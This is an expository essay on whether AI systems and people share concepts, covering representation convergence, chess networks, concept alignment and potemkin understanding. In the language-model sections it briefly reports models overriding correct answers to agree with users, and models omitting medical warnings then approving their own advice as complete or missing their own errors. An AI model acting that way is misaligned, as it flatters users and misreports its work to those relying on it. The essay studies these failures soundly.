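"Honest" resembles the coin. If someone lies at a steady rate, any large sample of their statements reveals roughly how honest they are. If they are truthful at work but lie to their family, samples from work and home show different rates of lying, so redundancy fails. Even a steady rate of false statements doesn't settle whether a true but misleading answer counts as honest, because that depends on what people expect of one another.

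"Harm" is harder still, because an observer can't identify it from the injury alone. A surgeon's incision and a stab wound may look alike, but whether the person was harmed also depends on consent, the alternatives and what matters to them. Two agents could agree about every physical consequence of an operation and disagree about whether it was harmful.

An AI system could instead learn what people call harm, using their judgments as the observables. This would yield a shared latent only if each group's judgments revealed it. Where groups disagree about which cases count as harm, the word may cover several concepts.

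### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) measured existing networks and proposed, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside, with pictures and texts as the shadows.

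The main test compares nearest neighbours. A vision model receives a set of pictures and a language model receives their captions. For each picture and its caption, researchers find the ten most similar pictures according to the vision model and the ten most similar captions according to the language model. The score is the share of neighbours the two lists have in common.

On captioned pictures from Wikipedia, better language models tended to agree more with vision models, although the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the agreement. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks resembled each other more than the weaker ones did.

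They suggest three causes. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one task, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also describe an idealised world in which convergence follows mathematically. Some networks learn by distinguishing things that occur together from things paired at random. With enough data, the similarity these networks assign to two things approaches, up to a constant,

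log [P(a and b together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

If robins and worms each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 4%, they appear together four times as often as they would by chance. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio gives a similarity of 2 bits. If every event has one picture and one description, and no two events share either, these frequencies are the same in the pictures and the descriptions. A network trained on the pictures and one trained on the text would then learn the same similarities.

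Real pictures and texts don't correspond one to one. A photograph of a robin leaves out its song. Huh and colleagues themselves note that the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to express in a picture. They suggest that representations of two kinds of data can agree only to the extent that the data share information.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the idea to networks that predict how an environment will change. It reports evidence that these networks also converge, within limits that depend on their design.

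### Later tests of the hypothesis

Part of the original evidence was an artifact of how researchers measured similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways in which larger models can score higher without being more alike. Some measures rise with the number of dimensions, even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

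To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairings many times, so that captions went with the wrong pictures, and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They set a threshold that unrelated pairings would exceed only 5% of the time, then rescaled the real score:

corrected score = (raw score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

Scores below the threshold count as 0. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

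Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centered kernel alignment, a common measure of overall arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 for shared nearest neighbours. They conclude that models are becoming more alike in which things they represent as close to each other, but not in the distances between them.

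In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. The original test used only 1,024 items, so the ten nearest neighbours made up about 1% of the collection. With so few pictures, the closest match to a car may be the only other car. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour in a vision model might be a car photographed from the same angle, while in a language model it might be a caption about the same make of car.

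When Koepke and colleagues expanded the collection to 15 million items, the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that text and image models had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of text models and pairs of image models still scored much higher, between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. Agreement between text and image models stayed stable only when the number of neighbours compared grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. The researchers also tested 55 language models. Among recent ones, the match with vision models stopped rising with ability when they measured ability by reasoning and knowledge tests, but the trend partly continued when they used tests closer to predicting text.

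Missing detail in the captions explains some of the gap, since more detailed captions improved the match. The improvement levelled off at 100–250 words, but a language model wrote these captions, so even the longer ones may have left out information the vision models used.

The drop to 0.008 also makes the disagreement look more complete than it is, because choosing a different but almost equally similar item counts as a miss. Koepke and colleagues also compared how models ranked similarities within each category of a standard set of labelled photographs. Vision and language models agreed 77–85% as much as vision models agreed with each other. The two kinds of model therefore share some fine structure, even though their exact nearest neighbours rarely match.

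Agreement also varies by item. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, rotated the representations of many models into a common space and measured how closely the representations agreed for each picture. Agreement was highest for clear, typical examples of a category and lowest for cluttered or ambiguous pictures. Translation may therefore work well for a robin on a branch but less well for unusual cases where people also hesitate.

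### What agreement between models shows about other minds

Models trained on the same data may converge only because they have picked up the same quirks of that data. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that convergence between models trained on different data is stronger evidence, and that convergence between models trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, is stronger still.

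But people produced both the text and the images. They photograph birds more often than soil bacteria, from human eye level and in visible light, and they write about what they notice. We would expect models trained on these records to agree whether all capable minds converge or only those that learn from human records do, so their agreement does little to show which is true. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people chose what to measure and built the instruments.

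Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that representations of different kinds of data share a structure but deny that this structure reveals fundamental reality. Their simplest counterexample is the dragon, which English texts, Portuguese texts and collections of pictures all place near serpents and monsters, even though dragons don't exist. Ramidi and Scharp attribute the shared structure to patterns in human experience, which people reproduce in words and images. *Reality and Practice* makes a related objection to the mathematics, which concerns only relations between representations and how often things occur together in the data, and so doesn't imply Plato's picture of reality.

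These objections don't show that other minds would have different concepts. Some evidence for shared concepts also comes from macaques, which don't learn categories from human text. Ramidi and Scharp discuss a study by Cichy and colleagues that found similar patterns of brain activity in people and macaques viewing the same 92 pictures of objects. But macaques share much of our evolutionary history and see objects of about the same size, so they are a poor guide to a mind with different senses and purposes.

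The narrower claim may be enough to predict what current language models will do, because those models learn from human records. Evidence about minds in general would have to come from systems that learn through other senses, at other scales or for other purposes, without people choosing their examples.

### How little communication could align two minds?

Even minds that could share a concept need a way to settle which one they mean. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) proposes a definition of concepts that makes the effort this takes measurable. It treats an agent's experience as a long string of data and concepts as parts of that string. Anyone must be able to recover any one missing piece, whether the whole or a part, from the rest. For example, if I is the whole record and P₁ and P₂ are its two concepts, I and P₁ must be enough to reconstruct P₂.

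Many divisions meet this condition, so Hu ranks them by their excess information:

K(P₁) + K(P₂) − K(I)

Here K is the length of the shortest program that produces the data, the measure Chaitin used for scientific theories. If the whole record takes 1,000 bits, and the two concepts it is divided into take 600 and 500 bits separately, the excess is 100 bits. A good division keeps related information together. Putting a robin's appearance in one part and its song in another would add to the excess if each helps to predict the other.

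In the process Hu calls dialectics, concepts compete to absorb new experience, and the way of dividing experience among them that gives the shortest total description is kept. Boundaries between concepts can therefore move, as they did when astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet.

To share a concept, one agent sends a "seed", such as a few examples, and the other applies the same procedure to its own experience to reconstruct the rest. A shorter seed reduces communication but requires more computation. In Hu's example, a speaker tells someone that avocados are edible. A few avocados or a short description is usually enough, because the listener already knows about fruit and can work out which other things belong to the concept. Explaining "horse" to people who have never seen one takes much longer, because the speaker has to supply the experience as well as the concept's boundary.

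The proposal shares some difficulties with other accounts based on compression. Nobody can calculate K in general, so agents have to use practical compression methods, and different methods may favour different concepts. There may also be no single best division. Suppose an agent's experience consists of 20 unrelated facts. Separating them wastes almost nothing, so all of the roughly 500,000 ways of sorting them into two groups are about equally good. Another agent couldn't work out which grouping is meant from efficiency alone, but it could with a seed of about 19 bits if both agents know the same facts and number the groupings the same way.

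## What happens to human concepts in a system that outplays people?

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from records that people made. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess and improved by playing against itself until it could beat the best human players. If it has human chess concepts, it can't have copied them from human games.

Chess also makes concepts unusually easy to study. Players have names for many strategic ideas, such as a knight outpost, an advanced square from which enemy pawns can't drive a knight away. Experts can label positions that show these ideas, and the Elo rating measures how well a person or program plays. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, adds that researchers can list every legal move and check any position with a strong chess engine,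 neither of which is possible for language. People and programs also have the same information about the board, so missing information can't explain differences between their concepts.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. The concepts ranged from whether a player still has both bishops to the formulas for king safety and mobility in Stockfish, a leading chess engine. They trained each probe on 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games and repeated the test at every layer and at many points during AlphaZero's training.

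Probes could detect many of the concepts in AlphaZero's network, mostly after about 32,000 of the million training steps. They generally did poorly on the raw board and on the untrained network, so training had made the information easier to extract. AlphaZero's evaluations also came to roughly match the piece values that beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen.

The match between AlphaZero's concepts and human ones is better evidence that different minds can arrive at the same concepts than agreement between models trained on human text and photographs. But AlphaZero plays the same game as people, with the same goal, so it doesn't show what a mind with other purposes would learn. Separate training runs also developed different preferences. In one well-known opening, two of four runs strongly favoured one reply and the other two another, although many experts consider the replies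 equally good.

For most concepts, the probes' accuracy rose over roughly the first ten of the 20 layers, then levelled off or fell. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either select a move or compute features that weren't on the study's list of concepts.

### Do human concepts disappear in deeper layers?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, give a more dramatic explanation for a similar pattern in another model. They argue that its deeper layers drift towards "alien representations". The model is a transformer with 270 million parameters. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained it on positions from 10 million human games, using Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning for each legal move. The model doesn't search through future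 moves, but it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in fast online games.

Lomasov and colleagues trained probes for six concepts, including knight outposts, control of the centre, and open files and diagonals. The probes detected the concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65% by layer 15, not far above guessing.

The researchers also collected 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, and had experts label them, 40 for each concept. Memorised openings don't help in Chess960, but the same strategic ideas apply. The table shows the average accuracy over the six concepts for probes trained on standard chess.

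| Probe | Activity it uses | Tested on standard chess | Tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vector | Last token | 82% | 74% |
| Logistic regression | Last token | 77% | 69% |
| Neural probe | All 79 tokens | 62% | 55% |

The paper describes the fall as 10–20%, but its detailed results show falls of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, averaging about 8. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract understanding, and that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking.

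A simpler explanation for the fading in deeper layers is that the network no longer needs the reasons for a prediction once it has worked the prediction out. According to Ruoss and colleagues, the version of the model that takes 79 tokens receives a position and one possible move, and predicts only the chance of winning, as one of 128 ranges, which takes just 7 bits to identify. It plays by comparing its predictions for all the legal moves. A knight outpost might raise the prediction from 55% to 62%, but only the 62% has to reach the output. Ruoss and colleagues list 16 layers for this model, so layer 15 is close to the output (Lomasov and colleagues count 18).

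If the target is the chance of winning, the information bottleneck would lead us to expect a network to drop a concept after using it. That is different from replacing the concept with an alien one. Chess players do something similar when they write down their moves without the reasons.

Other networks also use part of their deepest layers to represent the decision. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's methods. In its last layer, they found a feature that marks the square where the preferred piece will land, and others that mark winning or losing positions. They also found features in late layers for familiar tactics, such as checkmate threats, and some features they couldn't interpret.

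### How good were the probes?

Weak probes could also explain some of the low scores. The neural probe receives everything the logistic regression does, plus the activity at 78 other tokens. With suitable settings, it could reproduce the logistic regression's answers exactly, so its much lower accuracy must come from how it learned, perhaps from too few examples, and not from missing information.

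In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used the Strategic Test Suite to find concept vectors in AlphaZero. The collection has only 100 positions per theme, whereas McGrath and colleagues had at least 50,000 training positions for each concept. Schut and colleagues' vectors passed 90–92% of tests on new positions, even in layers at or near the network's outputs. One of those layers contains only 64 numbers, so the high score doesn't depend on searching a very large layer.

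The result shows that human concepts don't have to fade near the output of a chess network, but the comparison isn't exact. The networks have different designs, and a concept vector only has to score positions with the concept above positions without it, which is easier than labelling positions one at a time. The result also doesn't show that stronger networks keep more human concepts. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, AlphaZero with search was stronger than the 270-million-parameter model, but AlphaZero's network alone was weaker.

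Schut and colleagues also tested whether AlphaZero used these concepts. When they pushed the network's activity in the direction of a concept, it solved more of the puzzles that required that concept, especially if the concept vector had done well on new positions. Lomasov and colleagues didn't intervene in this way, so we can't tell from their results whether the early concepts influenced the model's moves.

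### Human concepts in late computation

In some networks, human concepts help explain what the deeper layers do. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which moves the chess network Leela would choose if its calculation stopped at each layer. More than half of the gain in playing strength came in the last three of its 15 layers. The late layers also put more weight on keeping the player's own king safe and reducing the opponent's threats.

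This caution sometimes caused mistakes. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer chose the winning move but the final output was a different move, often a quieter one. When the researchers reduced the weight on the opponent's threats near the end of the network, Leela solved 71.7% of these puzzles. They measured the weight with Stockfish's formulas, which may not match Leela's representation, but the familiar idea of a threat still helped them predict and correct the late layers' mistakes.

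Litman found another link between depth and named concepts in Maia-3, a network that imitates people at a chosen skill level. Litman raised the skill setting from 700 to 2500 Elo without changing the network's weights and measured which layers contributed most to each move. The average depth increased by 0.85 layers out of eight for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, and by 0.34 for the best other move in the same positions. This shows that a network can use deeper computation for a concept people know well, but not what a self-taught system would do, because Maia-3 learned from human games.

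Strong play can also look more human. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela built a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break through. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated the game as won. A transformer with 240 million parameters gave a 76% chance of a draw, and the game was drawn. The paper presents this as humanlike understanding, though one well-chosen game can't show how common it is.

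### Why Chess960 is harder to interpret

Accuracy fell on Chess960 for every concept and every probe, so the drop is probably not due to chance. The model may represent the concepts less clearly in unfamiliar positions. But the probes may also have learned patterns that hold only in standard chess, such as where pieces usually stand when a knight has an outpost.

The concept vectors' average of 74% also suggests that a good deal carried over. Training the probes on Chess960 positions alone didn't generally help, which isn't surprising with only 40 examples of each concept.

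Unfamiliar positions may be harder for people too. A strong player who recognises an outpost instantly in a common opening might need longer when the other pieces are in strange places. Lomasov and colleagues had experts label the positions but didn't compare the experts' speed or accuracy on the two kinds of chess, so we can't tell whether the model depends on familiar patterns more than people do.

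### Finding concepts that human games lack

Probes for named concepts can't find an idea that people haven't named. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for concepts without starting from a human list. It defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that can help someone solve a task.

The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. These positions were likely to involve ideas AlphaZero learned late in training. AlphaZero combines its network with a search through sequences of moves, so the researchers could compare the sequence it chose with sequences it scored lower.

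They then looked for a direction in the network's activity along which the positions in the preferred sequence scored higher at every step. They favoured directions that used few of the network's numbers. Here is an invented example with only three numbers:

| Step | Preferred sequence | Worse sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 2 | 5, 1, 3 | 2, 0, 2 |

The first number is higher in the preferred sequence at both steps, while neither of the others is consistently higher or lower. The concept would therefore be the direction of the first number. For plans that prevent something, such as losing a piece, the method searches for lower scores instead.

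A direction might fit one position by accident, so the researchers tested whether they could teach the concept to another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained this way improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The teachability test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

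To test for novelty, the researchers passed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They broke the activity from each set into basic patterns and tried to rebuild each concept from each set's patterns. A concept passed if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always rebuilt it more accurately than an equal number of patterns from human games. The test eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

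The novelty test shows that human games express a concept less fully than AlphaZero's games do. It doesn't rule out that grandmasters know the concept but avoid it because it is too risky or too hard to calculate.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the remaining concepts on four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions. Each player tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero had calculated for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to the players. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

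| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One concept involved improving the pieces' positions while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the enemy king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness made possible a queen sacrifice several moves later for a long-term advantage. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but this combination surprised the grandmaster. The grandmaster initially solved none of the four puzzles for this concept and later solved two of four new ones.

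Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But the split of 8, 3 and 2 implies a standard error across concepts of at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. The evidence for learning is weaker than the paper suggests, though still encouraging.

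The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, although the researchers used this kind of control for the AI students. The grandmasters may have learned to look for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely for players who routinely look for such moves. They call the study a proof of concept.

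The results probably mean that people can learn some concepts that have no established name. The researchers found the concepts hard to put into words, and described one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". The players learned from examples, much as children learn "bird" without a definition. But the researchers had filtered out most of the candidate concepts beforehand, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

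### From chess to language models

Sandmann and colleagues cite similar findings from language-model studies. In these studies, a middle layer contained the right answer, but later layers overrode it because of false examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user. In both chess and language, a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant concept.

The method for discovering new concepts is harder to apply outside chess. It requires a way to tell better plans from worse ones, which AlphaZero's search provides because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Mathematics and programming are closest to chess in this respect because a program can often check the answer, but most conversations have no comparable score.

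The novelty test also relied on a large collection of games by AlphaZero, which learned chess without human examples. Language models learn mainly from human text, so an idea that seems new may come from a specialist field or another language. Researchers could compare a model's solutions to mathematical problems with published ones, but the published record is much larger and less orderly than a database of chess games.

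Teaching would also be harder to assess. A grandmaster can test an unfamiliar plan by playing it out against an engine. If a language model had an unfamiliar concept of harm, people could learn to predict which cases it covers, but they would have no score for judging whether to adopt it.

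## How do mismatched concepts cause misunderstanding?

When two people use a word differently, one can follow the other's request exactly and still do the wrong thing. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues argue that this problem is an obstacle to giving AI systems human values, because what people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation.

Their example is an adult and a young child sharing juice. Young children tend to think that a tall, thin glass has more juice in it than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child with the wide glass may ask for more to make things fair, and an adult who doesn't realise how the child sees the glasses could mistake this for greed.

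Rane and colleagues also mention a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk. They attribute the death to the car having no concept of jaywalking. But a car with that concept could have caused the same accident if it had failed to detect the pedestrian in time, so the accident alone doesn't show that the car's concepts differed from human ones.

### Misreading what someone wants

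An AI system can try to learn what people want by watching what they do. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the rewards that would explain a person's actions, where a reward is a number for how much the person values an outcome. Standard versions assume that people plan with a complete and accurate picture of their situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when that picture is incomplete or inaccurate.

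In one example, Alice wants coffee. She prefers the bakery to the fast-food restaurant and always goes there if she thinks she can reach it. But the bakery is in a courtyard that can only be reached through an unlocked building. Alice treats all buildings as obstacles, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows about the unlocked building will conclude that she prefers fast food.

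An example with invented numbers shows how the mistake arises. Suppose the observer watches Alice in three neighbourhoods, each with a bakery and a fast-food restaurant. In the first, the bakery is on an open street and she goes there. In the other two, the bakery is in a closed courtyard and she goes to the restaurant. The observer starts with no opinion about which she prefers or whether she notices unlocked buildings. If both places seem accessible to her, the observer assumes a 10% chance that she picks the one she likes less.

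| Explanation | Calculation | Probability of the three walks |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery, notices unlocked buildings | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Prefers fast food, notices unlocked buildings | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Prefers the bakery, doesn't notice them | 0.9 × 1 × 1 | 0.9 |
| Prefers fast food, doesn't notice them | 0.1 × 1 × 1 | 0.1 |

The standard method considers only the first two explanations, so it gives a 90% probability that Alice prefers fast food. Rane and colleagues' method considers all four and infers her values and her picture of the situation together:

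P(values, picture | actions) ∝ P(actions | values, picture) × P(values, picture)

The joint method gives an 83% probability that she prefers the bakery. Without the walk on the open street as evidence, it would give only 36%, though the standard method would do much worse, at 1%.

Rane and colleagues tested both methods on simulated walkers in grid mazes where buildings were blocks of dark squares and a lighter "notch" marked a way through. The methods did equally well when the walker understood notches. When the walker ignored them and preferred the goal that was often enclosed, the standard method identified the wrong goal with high confidence. The joint method identified the right one, even though the walker reached it in only one of three mazes.

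The researchers then asked 100 people to make the same inferences. Between 98% and 99% correctly identified the walker's preference in the three easier scenarios, and 70% did so in the hard one. The instructions had warned them that a goal might seem inaccessible to someone who wasn't paying attention to notches, so we can't tell how many would have thought of this themselves. The joint method's answers correlated with people's at 0.97 and the standard method's at 0.76, but each correlation is based on only four scenarios.

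The paper also gives an upper limit on how much reward a system can lose by ignoring the person's picture of the situation:

largest reward × mismatch × γ ÷ (1 − γ)²

Here γ (gamma) is the weight on future rewards, between 0 and 1. The mismatch, which runs from 0 to 2, is the difference between what the person expects an action to do and what it really does. The limit rises steeply with γ. The last part of the formula is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 90 when γ is 0.9.

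This limit can't be tight in a case like Alice's, although Rane and colleagues call it tight. She expects a building to block her when it would let her through, which is a mismatch of 2. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the formula gives a limit of 180. But total reward then lies between −10 and 10, so the loss can't exceed 20. The formula shows that small mismatches can matter more when future rewards count for more, but it doesn't give the size of Alice's loss.

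The wrong inference has therefore been demonstrated in a simple simulation, but elsewhere it is only predicted. Rane and colleagues predict, for example, that a system could infer that people who don't claim financial support aren't interested in it, when they have never heard of it, or that a driver wants to hit a car, when the driver hasn't seen it in the blind spot.

Most of these examples involve missing information more than different concepts. Alice knows what an unlocked building is and would walk through one if somebody told her it was unlocked, but the child with the juice has to learn something new about volume. The mathematics represents both as a difference in the picture a person plans with, though one sentence could correct Alice's picture.

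### Do concepts have to come first?

Rane and colleagues argued in 2024 that concept alignment has to come before any attempt to align values, but their own method infers concepts and values together, using evidence about one to help infer the other. In the invented example, Alice's walk to the open bakery suggests that she likes it, which makes it more likely that she overlooked the way into the courtyards. The probability that she doesn't notice unlocked buildings rises from 50% to 92%.

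A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. A system has to be able to represent the concepts someone might be using before it can work out which ones they are using. Rane and colleagues gave their program two possibilities, that the walker understood notches or didn't. A program with only the first would have kept misreading the walker, however many mazes it watched. They acknowledge that real situations have far too many features for anyone to list the possibilities by hand.

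The example also covers only one direction of mismatch, in which the observer makes a distinction that the person doesn't. An AI system could instead lack a distinction that matters to the person. Suppose a patient chooses a doctor because the doctor asks permission before each step of an examination. A system that treats agreeing and not objecting as the same thing might attribute the choice to shorter waiting times. Considering several explanations wouldn't help if none included the patient's real reason.

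### Correct definitions and wrong uses

People often take a correct definition as a sign that someone understands a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is reasonable when judging people, because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define a haiku incorrectly and make the same mistake when writing one. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out the usual misunderstandings.

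A language model might correctly answer the questions we use to test people's understanding of a concept, yet misunderstand the concept in ways that people don't. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had correctly defined.

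| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 55% | about 28% |
| Produce an example that meets set conditions | 40% | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% | 40% |

The researchers doubled the share of wrong answers to get the first rate, so that guessing between "yes" and "no" would count as 100% failure. In *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critic on the forum LessWrong objects that the doubling makes the results look worse. The critic also halves the other two rates, which seems to be a mistake, since the paper doubled only the first.

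The critic's other objections are stronger. Students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and the study didn't measure how often people fail the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues only give examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Some of the material for the psychology questions was also unusual. Behavioural scientists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Even so, the critic doubts that people who could define the concepts would fail 20–30% of the time, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

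A wrong answer can also come from a lack of skill. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem with a rhyming word, and then recognised that its word didn't rhyme. If it had a different concept of rhyme, we would expect it to accept its own word. It seems instead to have understood what a rhyme is but failed to produce one.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested for such contradictions by having models produce examples and non-examples of a concept, then judge them in a separate conversation. GPT-4o disagreed with itself in about 32% of cases and the reasoning model o3-mini in about 2% (the paper again reports twice these figures). A model that often contradicts itself doesn't have one stable concept that differs from ours, but a model that rarely does so might either have such a concept or be applying the human one correctly.

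*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how that ability shows up on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's false beliefs because the question is confusingly worded. A model may likewise fail because it can't answer in the required format.

One way to separate the two is to give a model help and see whether it improves. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) gave small open models stories about what people know and believe. Llama-3.1-8B identified a character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the character's behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. For example, a model might recognise that Alice doesn't know the building is unlocked and still predict that she will walk through it.

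Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised the second figure to 63.2%, which means much of the failure was in using information the model already had. But help with one use of a concept can worsen another. When the prompt instead included a solved example, Llama's accuracy at predicting behaviour rose to 66.0%, while its accuracy at judging behaviour fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues caution that an improvement doesn't prove the model had all the necessary knowledge beforehand.

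### Do newer models still do this?

The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested are now old. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied a similar test to five newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) instead of verbal concepts. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid.

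For each of 400 puzzles, the models had to complete five extra tasks: write a program for the rule, recognise valid examples, produce a new example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from a finished grid. GPT, Gemini and Claude solved 84–89% of the puzzles in their standard form. The five models passed all five extra tasks on only 21–58% of the puzzles.

Some of this drop comes simply from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model with an 85% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 44% of the time if the results were independent. To find out whether different tasks revealed more failures than one repeated task, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. Five different tasks exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for the same task run five times. When they left out the task of producing a new example,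 the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of these failures therefore look like general unreliability, which repeating a single task would also have exposed.

Beger and colleagues also report that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was correct but its answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. A low figure is almost guaranteed here, because a completely correct program can't agree with a wrong answer. It would be more informative to know how often models with a correct program gave wrong answers.

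On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five tasks more than 8% of the time. The researchers had checked only that a colleague could solve each puzzle in its standard form, so we don't know how people would do on the other tasks. They also ran the models mostly at low reasoning effort, and higher effort might have improved the results.

Newer models can also understand an unfamiliar idea in outline but then calculate with a familiar one. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro everyday descriptions of worlds with different physics, from which they had to work out the laws and make predictions. In the hardest world, which changed four areas of physics, the models almost always predicted the right direction of change but often calculated its size using ordinary physics. They passed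 none of the 15 runs in that world and 6 of 15 in each of two simpler worlds.

These numbers are small, and a physics student might well make the same mistakes. The models were also poor at finding their own errors, reporting none in at least two-thirds of the runs that contained one.

Consistency doesn't guarantee that a model has the right concept either. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to produce something using a concept and then judge it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they judged their own examples of a concept but only 0.60 when they judged lists of examples.

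The more consistent models were also more likely to repeat medical mistakes that doctors had identified, even after the researchers accounted for the models' scores on medical exam questions. For example, a model might leave an urgent warning out of its advice and then approve the advice as complete. This link is based on ten models and doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about that concept.

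None of these studies repeats the test on the original 32 concepts, and the 2025 failure rates may no longer hold. Models from 2026 still sometimes state a rule correctly and misapply it, but the newer results are better evidence that the models are unreliable than that their concepts differ from ours.

### Users whose concepts are not the majority's

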